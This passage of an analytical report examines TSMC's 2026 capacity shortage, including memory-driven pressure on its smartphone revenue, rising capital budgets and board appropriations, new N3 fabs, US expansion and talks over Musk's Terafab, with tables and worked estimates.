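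Musk had told Reuters a week earlier that his own companies would build and operate Terafab, and that TSMC could sublet part of it, according to iNews24. On 10 October he told a gathering of Tesla fans that he had visited TSMC's and Samsung's fabs and found that they didn't use custom-made machines. He planned to start with standard equipment, modify it to work faster and build his own machines wherever production was too slow.

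These positions are hard to reconcile because TSMC gets its yields by controlling every step, and a landlord who wants to rebuild the machines would interfere with that. People in the chip industry also told iNews24 that manufacturers feared teaching a customer enough to become a competitor, though Wei didn't give this as his reason. Leasing separate halves of the site might satisfy both men, but would make TSMC more of a tenant than a partner.

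The talks had produced no agreement by mid-October, and Tan said that month that Intel would keep working on the project. Even with an agreement, Terafab would need the same construction and ramp-up as any other fab.

### "No intention of leaving business to others"

Wei sounded more combative in October than earlier in the year. He ended his prepared remarks by saying, in effect, that TSMC wanted to win all the business it could and leave none to others, according to the Chinese transcript of the call in Zhang's *台积电法说会* (2026). Deutsche Bank's analysts thought this was the most important thing he said that day, and took it to mean that TSMC would expand fast enough to leave very little business for Samsung and Intel.

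Wei couldn't yet keep his promise, because TSMC was turning away orders and so leaving business to others. Three months earlier, he had been happy for Intel to take some of the packaging. His remark makes more sense as a message to customers choosing a foundry for 2028 or later. If they believed TSMC would have enough wafers by then, they had less reason to spend money and engineers on a second design.

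TSMC was also competing with its rivals for equipment. In July Chan asked whether Intel and Samsung might reserve more of the EUV machines that ASML planned to make in 2028. Wei didn't answer that part of the question.

Deutsche Bank's note lists the risks to TSMC's position, including that tight capacity could give competitors an opening and that governments could push customers towards other foundries. The analysts said their valuation of TSMC's shares already allowed for pressure on American companies to buy from Intel. Wei's estimates of how long it takes to change foundry don't cover that risk, because a company under political pressure might order from Intel even if TSMC had wafers to spare.

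## The memory shortage and TSMC's smartphone business

Phone and PC makers need memory chips as well as the processors TSMC makes, and AI demand made memory scarce too. In January 2026 Wei said expensive memory would hold back sales of phones and PCs without hurting TSMC. The company's smartphone revenue grew in the first half of the year. In the third quarter it was about the same as a year earlier, while TSMC's total revenue was 41% higher.

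### How AI made ordinary memory scarce

Phones and PCs keep the data they are working on in DRAM, a type of memory chip. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in accelerators is also DRAM. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make both kinds, and when AI companies offered high prices for HBM, all three had a reason to move wafers from conventional DRAM to HBM.

HBM uses about three times as much silicon as ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data, according to Micron. The vertical connections through a stack take up space on each die, and one bad die can ruin the whole stack.

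Suppose a memory maker produces 100,000 wafers of ordinary DRAM a month and moves 15,000 of them to HBM. Its supply of ordinary DRAM falls by 15%. Those 15,000 wafers now hold only as much data as 5,000 ordinary wafers would, so the company's total memory output falls by 10%. AI servers also use ordinary DRAM alongside their central processors, so demand for it rises as supply falls.

Besides moving wafers, Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply larger customers in faster-growing businesses.

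Prices rose steeply because phone makers can't sell phones without memory, and new memory fabs take years to build. The 65% to 90% increase that Culpan reported for the first quarter of 2026 would have been hard for any phone maker to absorb, especially makers of cheap phones. Suppose memory costs $25 in a phone that sells for $150, and $60 in one that sells for $1,000. If memory prices double, the added cost is 17% of the cheap phone's price but only 6% of the expensive one's. The maker of the cheap phone can charge more, put in less memory or make fewer phones, and any of these would probably reduce its sales.

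The move to HBM also added to the demand for TSMC's wafers. Each HBM stack sits on a base die, a chip that controls the memory above it. In April TSMC listed HBM base dies among the products that use N3, so some of them needed the same production lines as phone processors.

### What Wei predicted

In TSMC's prepared remarks, Wei warned of risks from tariffs and rising component prices, particularly in price-sensitive consumer markets, and said TSMC would be prudent in its planning. The remarks were more cautious than his January forecast, which is often shortened to "no impact", although that omits part of what he said.

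Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked what TSMC was assuming about shipments of PCs and smartphones. Wei said he expected memory prices to rise and unit growth to be "very minimal". But he said TSMC hadn't seen its customers change their behaviour, because it supplied the chips for most high-end smartphones, whose sales depend less on the price of memory.

Arthur Lai of Macquarie later asked about weaker consumer demand in 2026 and particularly in 2027. Jeff Su, the head of investor relations, restated this as a question about 2027 alone. Wei answered "For TSMC, no impact" and said that most of his customers now concentrated on high-end phones or PCs and were giving TSMC "a very healthy forecast, this year and next year".

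Wei was therefore predicting that customers would keep ordering, based on the forecasts they had given him. A phone maker's January forecast is only a plan, which it can cut if its phones sell badly in the summer. His argument about expensive phones is more persuasive, though it doesn't quite justify "no impact". Buyers who are less sensitive to price may still keep an old phone for another year, and TSMC also makes chips for cheaper phones.

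### How TSMC's view changed

In April, Sunny Lin of UBS asked Wei whether weaker consumer demand was affecting orders for phone and PC chips. Wei conceded that memory prices "definitely" had some impact on price-sensitive markets. TSMC had seen "a little bit softer market", though high-end smartphones were still doing better.

On a call in July, TSMC said that consumer and price-sensitive markets were "being challenged" by component prices and economic uncertainty. At the end of the call, Wei said that consumer products were not in high demand.

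According to Zhang's transcript of the October call, Wei said component prices and the economy were still affecting these markets, so TSMC was being prudent in planning for 2027. In January he had expected no impact in 2027. He also said on the October call that demand for advanced processes remained extremely strong, and that smartphones were helping to drive demand for N2.

None of this hurt TSMC's total sales. In January, the company forecast that its 2026 revenue would grow by close to 30%, and in October it raised that forecast to about 44%. Wei was right if he meant only that expensive memory wouldn't stop TSMC from growing.

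Memory prices could also affect TSMC's AI business. On the July call, Chan pointed out that memory had become a large part of what companies spend on AI. If a cloud provider spends $20 of a $100 server budget on memory and the price of memory doubles, the same servers will cost $120. If the provider can't raise its budget, it has to buy a sixth fewer servers, and so fewer of TSMC's chips. Wei answered only that TSMC's AI growth was getting "stronger and stronger and stronger". The cloud providers apparently raised their budgets, since TSMC's HPC revenue in the third quarter was 68% higher than a year earlier.

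### Smartphone revenue in dollars

Smartphones fell from 32% of TSMC's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 22% in the second quarter of 2026. Smartphone revenue fell from about $10.8 billion to $8.8 billion, or 18%. Much of this decline appears to be seasonal, because phone makers buy more chips around the autumn launch of new phones. Smartphone revenue had fallen by about 15% between the same two quarters a year earlier.

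A comparison with the same quarter of the previous year removes most of this seasonal effect. The table multiplies the smartphone share by total revenue in each quarter:

| Quarter | Smartphone revenue | A year earlier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $10.8bn | $9.4bn | +15% |
| Q1 2026 | $9.3bn | about $7bn | about +33% |
| Q2 2026 | $8.8bn | about $8bn | about +10% |
| Q3 2026 | $9.8bn | $9.9bn | −1% |

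The third-quarter comparison uses revenue of $46.72 billion for 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*) and $33.10 billion for 2025 (TSMC, 2025). Smartphones accounted for 21% of revenue in the 2026 quarter and 30% in the 2025 quarter.

Two of the older figures are estimates. Statementdog's transcript, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), gives a 19% rise in smartphone revenue from the second quarter of 2025 to the third, which implies about $8 billion for the second quarter. The figure for the first quarter of 2025 is the year's total minus the other three quarters, so it is the least reliable in the table.

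TSMC also rounds the revenue shares to whole percentages, so the true change in smartphone revenue in the third quarter of 2026 could have been anywhere from a 5% fall to a 3% rise. Growth had clearly slowed since the start of the year, but smartphone revenue over the first three quarters was still roughly 12% higher than in 2025.

The strong first quarter is weak evidence for Wei's forecast. Advanced wafers take about three months to make, so much of that quarter's revenue came from orders that phone makers placed in 2025, before the steepest increases in memory prices. The third-quarter results are a better test, and they fit the forecast less well.

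Because wafer prices rose, smartphone revenue fell less in the third quarter than the number of wafers sold. If phone makers paid 5% more per wafer than a year earlier, a 1% fall in revenue means they bought about 6% fewer wafers. The fall was probably larger, because some had also moved to N2, which costs even more per wafer. The number of phone processors may have fallen less than the number of wafers, because a denser process fits more processors on each wafer.

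The usual autumn increase in smartphone revenue was also smaller, at 10% from the second quarter to the third, compared with 19% in 2025. 3DTested's *TSMC posts record quarter results as skyrocketing AI and HPC demand* attributes most of the 2025 increase to Apple's iPhone 17. Apple is such an important customer that a change in the date of a phone launch could move a lot of revenue from one quarter to another, so a single flat quarter doesn't establish a trend.

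N2 probably supplied much of the increase in smartphone revenue. Its share of wafer revenue rose from 3% in the second quarter to 8% in the third. If wafers bring in about 85% of TSMC's revenue, N2 sales rose from $1 billion to $3.2 billion, while smartphone revenue rose by only about $1 billion. If phone makers bought even half of the additional N2 wafers, their total spending on older nodes didn't grow, though it normally does in the third quarter.

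Fourth-quarter results should make this clearer, but TSMC hadn't reported them by early December. The midpoint of the company's forecast is $53.3 billion in total revenue. Smartphones would need to account for about 20% of that to match the $10.8 billion they brought in a year earlier.

### Why the falling share is misleading

Even if phone makers had spent as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue would still have fallen from 30% to 21%. AI accounts for nearly all of that drop, because HPC revenue grew by about $12.9 billion over the year, or 95% of TSMC's total growth.

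The same growth makes it impossible to test what Wei said about PCs, because TSMC also counts PC processors as HPC. If PC makers had cut their orders by $500 million in the third quarter, HPC revenue would have grown by 68% instead of 71%, and nobody outside the company would have known why.

TSMC separately reports its revenue from chips for digital consumer electronics. That revenue fell 12% from the second quarter to the third, which fits Wei's description of weak consumer demand. But these chips bring in only about 1% of TSMC's revenue, and the drop is weak evidence about demand for PCs.

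### Did phone makers lose wafers or customers?

Flat smartphone revenue could mean that phone makers wanted fewer chips, or that they wanted more and TSMC gave the wafers to AI companies.

AI companies may well have taken some of the wafers. High-end phones and accelerators both use N3, and TSMC couldn't meet the demand for it. In January, Wei said that TSMC had to supply "a lot of wafers" to its phone and PC customers as well, and was trying hard to narrow the gap. This suggests that some of those customers also wanted more than they were getting. The shortage didn't ease later in the year. Park (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, reports that TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

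The evidence for weaker demand comes mostly from Wei. In July, Felix Pan of KGI Securities asked about older nodes, and Wei said that the only chips in short supply there were those related to AI, such as chips that manage power in data centres. TSMC had room to make more chips for other products, including consumer ones, so a lack of capacity can't explain why customers weren't ordering more of them. This is less certain for phone processors made on N3.

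Wei's admissions are fairly credible because they went against what he had said in January. But he has a reason to prefer this explanation, because a phone maker that blames its own customers for a bad year is more likely to stay with TSMC than one that thinks TSMC gave its wafers to Nvidia.

Better evidence would have to come from the phone industry:

| Evidence | If phone makers lost wafers | If they lost customers |
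|---|---|---|
| Stocks of unsold phone processors | Low | Rising |
| Orders to TSMC | Larger than TSMC's deliveries | Delayed or cancelled |
| Expensive phones in shops | Sold out, with long waits | Easy to find, perhaps discounted |
| Phone chips from fabs with spare capacity | Steady sales | Falling sales |

Shipments of high-end phones would be more useful than shipments for the whole phone market. Most of the phones that expensive memory makes unaffordable are cheap ones, and TSMC earns relatively little from each of those. The market could shrink by 10% while sales of expensive phones grew. If high-end shipments rose while TSMC's smartphone revenue stayed flat, lost wafers would be the likelier explanation, unless phone makers were using up old stocks of processors.

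A phone maker's shift from N3 to N2 could also be mistaken for lost capacity. TSMC's revenue figures don't show whether the company had planned the move for years, and so lost nothing, or moved early because of the N3 shortage and had to pay for a newer process sooner than it wanted.

Weaker demand probably explains more of the third-quarter result than lost wafers do. Wei had been describing a softer phone market since April, and TSMC was adding N2 capacity that phone makers could use. This explanation is weakest for the most expensive phones, which need the scarcest wafers and, according to Wei, were doing well.

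Even a real fall in orders could have been caused by a memory maker's lack of capacity. A company that can get memory for only 9 million phones will order only 9 million processors from TSMC, even if its customers would have bought 10 million phones. TSMC would record the smaller order as weaker demand, although the cause was that Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron had used their capacity to make memory for AI.

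## April to November 2026: the budget rises and the shortage persists

By October 2026 TSMC had raised the midpoint of its capital budget for the year from $54 billion to $62 billion, and its revenue growth forecast from close to 30% to about 44%. C.C. Wei still described the gap between supply and demand as large. He said he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded (Zheng, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

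| Date of call | 2026 capital budget | Forecast 2026 revenue growth | Revenue in the latest quarter | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $52bn to $56bn | close to 30% | $33.7bn | 62.3% |
| April | towards the high end of $52bn to $56bn | above 30% | $35.9bn | 66.2% |
| July | $60bn to $64bn | slightly above 40% | $40.2bn | 67.7% |
| October | $60bn to $64bn | about 44% | $46.7bn | 66.4% |

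TSMC's revenue reached or passed the top of its guidance in each of the first three quarters of 2026. The company forecast revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion for the fourth quarter. Analysts had expected about $50.4 billion, according to Zhang.

Profit grew even faster than sales. TSMC (2026) reported that second-quarter net income was 77% higher than a year earlier. That income included gains of NT$63 billion on shares in Vanguard, a smaller foundry. Without those gains, earnings per share would have risen by about 63%.

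### The budget grew with sales

The budget increase looks smaller beside the new sales forecast:

January: $54bn ÷ $158.6bn = 34.0%

October: $62bn ÷ $175.7bn = 35.3%

TSMC was therefore planning to spend only a slightly larger share of its 2026 revenue than it had planned in January. On the October call, the company repeated that revenue would outpace capex if it did its job right, according to AlphaSense's summary of the call, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*. But in 2026 capex would grow faster than revenue. Spending $60 billion to $64 billion would raise capex by 47% to 56% from 2025, while revenue would rise by 44%.

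TSMC could have afforded to spend more. In the first three quarters its operations generated about NT$2.4 trillion in cash, and it spent NT$1.29 trillion of that, or 54%, on capex. Its cash and marketable securities grew from $98 billion at the start of the year to $126 billion at the end of September, twice the midpoint of the budget.

TSMC may not spend the whole budget. Capex was $11.1 billion in the first quarter, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third. To reach the range, TSMC would have to spend $19 billion to $23 billion in the fourth, more than in any of the previous three. It also spent less than it originally planned in 2022 and 2023. By October 2022 it had already cut that year's budget, but in October 2026 it left the range unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported. With less than three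 months left, management should have had a good idea of how much it would spend by year-end.

TSMC kept the same percentage split as in January, so the budget for every category rose with the total. Advanced processes would get $42 billion to $51 billion, and packaging, testing, masks and related items $6 billion to $13 billion. Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs suggested in July that TSMC report packaging separately. Wei said the company needed to be able to move money to whichever tools were holding up production.

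### Why demand kept rising

On TSMC's April call, Wei attributed part of the new demand to agentic AI, which he described as a shift from a "query mode" to a "command and action mode". Unlike a chatbot that answers a question, an AI agent works through a task in many steps, and the model has to process more tokens at each step.

Agents also need more CPUs (ordinary central processors). When an agent fixes a bug in a program, an accelerator runs the model, which writes a change to the code. A CPU then compiles the program and runs the tests, and the model reads the results before trying again. Answering a simple question requires much less CPU work.

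In July, Wei said agentic AI was bringing about a "resurgence" of the CPU in AI data centres. He thought TSMC would benefit whichever type of CPU won, because almost all the designers were its customers. But CPUs use the same advanced processes as accelerators, so the added demand made the shortage worse. Extra accelerators are of little use to a cloud provider that can't get the CPUs to go with them, and Wei told Laura Chen of Citigroup that TSMC was working with customers to divide its wafers between CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators in the right proportions.

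TSMC doesn't count CPUs as AI accelerators, so demand for them came on top of the 50-something percent annual growth it had forecast for accelerators in January. When Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked in July whether that forecast was still right, Wei said growth would be stronger but gave no new number. In October TSMC repeated the old range and said the result would probably be higher, according to AlphaSense.

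Wei gave another reason in October, saying that wider use of open-source AI models would make AI cheaper to use and increase demand for advanced chips. That is possible but not inevitable. If a better model halves the computing needed for each task, total demand rises only if people do more than twice as many tasks.

Larger budgets at the cloud providers also mattered, though TSMC said little about their size. Wei mentioned "very strong" signals from the providers in April and July. Chiam and colleagues had already found that analysts' forecasts of Google's 2026 spending roughly doubled by March.

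When TSMC reported its third-quarter results on 15 October, investors were increasingly worried about whether AI spending would pay off and whether companies could keep financing it, according to another article by Zhang, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期*. The shares and bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing and buys a lot of Nvidia's chips, had fallen sharply that week. On the day of the results, the main Taiwanese share index suffered its sixth-largest daily loss in points, Focus Taiwan reported. TSMC's order book was still full, but it would probably be one of the last places for a financing problem to show up, since customers commit to wafers so far ahead.

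Some of the budget increase went to higher prices rather than extra capacity. Wei had named higher equipment prices as the second reason for the July revision, after customers' demand. If the tools and buildings in the January plan had become 5% more expensive (a hypothetical figure), the plan would have cost $2.7 billion more, about a third of the $8 billion increase.

### "No bottlenecks", then tight supply

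In July, Wendell Huang said TSMC didn't foresee any bottlenecks to its expansion. By September, news reports were describing shortages of chipmaking tools. In October, Huang said that tool supply was tight but that TSMC had been working with its suppliers well in advance, according to Zhang's transcript.

These statements are in tension but could both be true. A tool delays TSMC only if it arrives too late for its building. TSMC buys so much, and orders so early, that it might get its tools on time while smaller buyers wait. But Wei's account in April suggests equipment was already limiting how much TSMC could speed up. He said the company was trying to "pull in all the equipment as we can" and pressing its suppliers to go faster, yet supply was still very tight.

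Huang was probably talking about the existing plan, for which TSMC had already reserved tools. Adding to that plan would have been harder, because a customer that asked for more wafers in July needed TSMC to find machines that nobody had ordered a year earlier. ASML had just announced that it would increase its EUV capacity, but for 2028.

Huang said in April that events in the Middle East would probably raise the prices of some chemicals and gases, but he expected no disruption in the near term. Fabs use helium and hydrogen, and TSMC had several suppliers of both and some in stock. Taiwan also generates much of its electricity from imported natural gas, and the government said it had secured enough until at least May.

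### New fabs for an old node

In October 2025 Wei had said that TSMC's new buildings would go to N2, and that any extra N3 wafers would have to come from existing lines. Six months later he changed his mind. TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a node once it has reached its target, he said in April, but it would now build new N3 fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. In October it added a fourth:

| N3 fab | Planned start of volume production |
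|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan, first new fab | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new fab | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC's decision to build new N3 fabs was the clearest sign that it expected the shortage to last. N3 entered volume production at the end of 2022, and the last two fabs will open more than five years after that. Foundries don't usually build for a node that old, because their largest customers are moving to the next one. TSMC was betting that enough accelerators, HBM base dies and car chips would stay on N3 to fill the new fabs for years.

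The second new fab in Tainan is due to start production 15 to 20 months after TSMC announced it. Wei usually says a fab takes two to three years, so TSMC had presumably prepared the site already. The date is only for the first production wafers, and the ramp-up will take longer.

Wei said in October that TSMC was expanding at an unprecedented pace, with nearly 20 fabs in progress. TSMC normally works on four or five at a time, according to Zhang. (The figure is nearly 25 in the summary of Zhang's article on the call, but nearly 20 in the transcript below it and in other accounts.) TSMC planned 13 fabs for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and another five or six abroad over the next several years.

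TSMC had begun preparing capacity for its A14 process, but that capacity won't help with the shortage soon because A14 won't reach volume production until 2028.

### Arizona and Texas

In July TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plan, for a total of $265 billion. The new money would pay for packaging plants and more fabs for N2 and newer processes. Wei first said there would be "many" fabs, then said probably four or more, counting the packaging plants.

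That is roughly what $100 billion would buy at Bajarin's estimate of $30 billion per wafer fab, since packaging plants are cheaper. Sunny Lin of UBS and Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna asked for a timetable. Wei said TSMC had a plan and was moving as fast as it could, but the schedule would depend on the market and customers. The $265 billion is therefore a long-term promise with no annual amounts. It is more than four times TSMC's worldwide capital budget for 2026, and TSMC was building most of that year's new capacity in Taiwan.

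TSMC then began looking beyond Arizona. In October, Wei confirmed that TSMC had sent a team to Texas to assess whether it could expand there. Most of its large American customers kept asking for more capacity, and the US government had offered help, according to Newtalk's *台積電法說》合作Terafab有譜？* (2026). TSMC hadn't decided to invest and was still in talks about using Musk's Terafab.

Customers in North America provided 79% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, so it had commercial as well as political reasons to build near them. But in October TSMC said the higher cost of overseas fabs would lower its 2026 gross margin by close to two percentage points, the low end of its earlier forecast. It expected the effect to widen to three to four points over the next few years as more American fabs started up. On 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, that would reduce gross profit by $5 billion to $7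 billion a year.

The start of N2 production was costing less than expected. In July, Huang estimated that it would lower the margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2026. That is about two points over the whole year, the bottom of the range he gave in January.

### How many more wafers?

TSMC doesn't publish its monthly capacity for each node, so outsiders rely on press estimates. TrendForce put N3 at about 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026, and Tom's Hardware expected N2 to reach about 90,000 by the end of the year.

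At its symposium earlier in the year, TSMC had projected that N2 capacity would grow about 70% a year through 2028. Yu asked in July whether this was still right, and Wei said the figure was "now bigger", without giving a new one. In October, Wei said annual N2 capacity would more than double in 2027.

That sounds like a large upward revision, but it may not be one. "Annual capacity" probably means the number of wafers TSMC can make over the whole year, whereas the press estimates are monthly rates at the end of it. Suppose N2 capacity rises steadily from 30,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026 to 90,000 at the end, and then grows 70% in 2027:

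2026: average of 60,000 a month × 12 = 720,000 wafers

2027: average of 121,500 a month × 12 = 1,458,000 wafers

The annual total doubles even though the monthly rate grows only 70% during 2027. So Wei could have been describing almost the same plan in October that TSMC had shown at the symposium.

Revenue is better evidence of what TSMC actually delivered. This table assumes, as before, that wafers bring in about 85% of total revenue:

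| Node | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | – | – | – | $1.0bn | $3.2bn |
| N3 | $6.5bn | $8.0bn | $7.6bn | $10.3bn | $13.1bn |
| N5 | $10.4bn | $10.0bn | $11.0bn | $11.3bn | $11.1bn |

N3 revenue doubled in a year without a new N3 fab. Higher prices explain part of the increase, but if customers were paying 10% more per wafer, TSMC still sold over 80% more N3 wafers. Some of these would have come from lines that TSMC had equipped earlier but not yet filled, and others from converted N5 tools. N5 revenue held up surprisingly well even though the node was losing tools, perhaps because TSMC was raising N5 prices and getting more wafers from the remaining tools.

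Packaging was also still short. In October TSMC confirmed that its plans for packaging supply include a deal with GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that makes chips on older processes. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, described the deal in a headline as a $2 billion order for silicon interposers and the first time that this part of CoWoS would come from the United States. An interposer is mostly wiring, so it doesn't need an advanced process. Buying interposers elsewhere lets TSMC use its own space and staff for harder work.

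Packages are also getting larger. TSMC is developing one the size of 14 reticles, or about 12,000 square millimetres. A square package of that area is about 110 mm on each side. A two-by-two block of them would measure about 310 mm from corner to corner, so it would fit on a square panel 300 mm wide but not on a round wafer 300 mm across. TSMC is developing a panel method, called CoPoS, mainly to lower costs. In July, Wei said it would take about another year to mature.

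### What the board approved in November

In November TSMC's board appropriated about $41 billion for new capacity. That equals two-thirds of the midpoint of the 2026 capital budget, but it isn't a budget for any particular year.

An appropriation is the board's permission to begin particular projects, regardless of when TSMC pays for them, whereas the capital budget covers one calendar year. If the board approves a fab in November, TSMC can sign contracts immediately but may pay for the building in 2027 and for some of the tools in 2028.

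The totals for 2025 show how far apart the two measures can be. According to 3DTested, the board appropriated these amounts that year, some of which TSMC would spend in 2026 or later:

$17.1bn + $15.2bn + $20.7bn + $15.0bn = $68.0bn

TSMC's capex in 2025 was $40.9 billion. In 2026 the gap between the board's appropriations and the company's spending widened. The board appropriated a record $45.0 billion in February, $29.4 billion in August and $41 billion in November. At these three meetings alone, it authorised about $115 billion, nearly twice the most that TSMC expected to spend that year.

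News reports often confuse the two. For example, IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC greenlights $29.4bn expansion budget* (2026) calls the August appropriation a "capital budget". Readers who compared that $29.4 billion with the $60 billion to $64 billion TSMC announced in July might have thought the company was cutting its spending.

Appropriations are more useful as a clue to later spending. The board authorised a total of at least $183 billion in 2025 and 2026. If TSMC spends $62 billion in 2026, its capex for the two years will be about $103 billion, leaving at least $80 billion of approved spending for 2027 and later. The remainder could be larger because some of the $103 billion came from appropriations made before 2025. TSMC might delay or drop some projects if demand weakened.

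### Forecasts for 2027

In October TSMC said it was too early to give a figure for capital spending after 2026. Wei had hinted at the direction in July, when he told JPMorgan's Gokul Hariharan "you bet that will continue to increase". Analysts made their own estimates, which Zhang took from Bloomberg:

| Forecaster | TSMC's capex in 2027 | Increase over $62bn |
|---|---|---|
| Average of analysts surveyed by Bloomberg | $75bn | 21% |
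| Goldman Sachs | $85bn | 37% |
| UBS | $90bn | 45% |

The $80 billion or more that TSMC has approved but not yet spent falls within this range, which makes the forecasts plausible, although the company won't spend all of it in 2027.

In early October Goldman Sachs also raised its forecast for 2028 to $98 billion, according to another headline on Wallstreetcn. If TSMC spent $62 billion in 2026 and then followed Goldman's forecasts, the three-year total would be $245 billion, above the $200 billion that Bruce Lu suggested in January. In July, Huang said only that the total would be "even more significantly higher" than that of the previous three years.

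These are forecasts of spending rather than output. If tools keep getting more expensive, or if more of the new fabs are in the United States, $85 billion in 2027 will buy fewer wafers than the same amount buys now. Most of the 2027 money will not affect supply until the end of the decade.

### Did the gap narrow?

The supply of AI computing grew quickly throughout the shortage. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centres, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024, or growing about 2.5 times a year.

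TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing grew by 68% in the year to the third quarter. Computing power grew faster, by a factor of 2.5 on Epoch AI's estimate, because each generation of chips does more work for the money. Together, these figures suggest that chip buyers were getting about 50% more computing for each dollar TSMC received (2.5 / 1.68 ≈ 1.5). The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's estimate runs to mid-2026 and includes chips from other foundries, while TSMC's category includes PC and console chips.

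Fast growth in supply doesn't mean that the shortage was easing. Suppose customers want 130 wafers and TSMC can make 100. The next year, TSMC makes 150:

| | First year | Demand grows 38% | Demand grows 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers wanted | 130 | 180 | 195 |
| Wafers made | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Wafers missing | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Share of demand met | 77% | 83% | 77% |

If demand also grows 50%, customers get the same share of the wafers they want, but the shortfall in wafers grows by half. If demand grows 38%, the shortfall stays the same and customers get a larger share of what they want. When Wei says the gap is large, he might mean the number of wafers or the share, and he has refused to give a figure.

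Still, most of the evidence suggests that the gap didn't narrow much in 2026, and it may have widened. TSMC raised its growth forecast by 14 percentage points after January, and customers were asking for more at the end of that period than at the start. TSMC reportedly planned to charge them 10% to 15% extra in 2027 for HPC capacity beyond what they had ordered, which would make little sense if it expected to have spare wafers. It also expected supply to be even tighter that year.

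Wei had warned in January that the new spending would add little capacity before 2028. The $8 billion TSMC added in July could increase capacity sooner only where it went to tools for clean rooms that were nearly ready.
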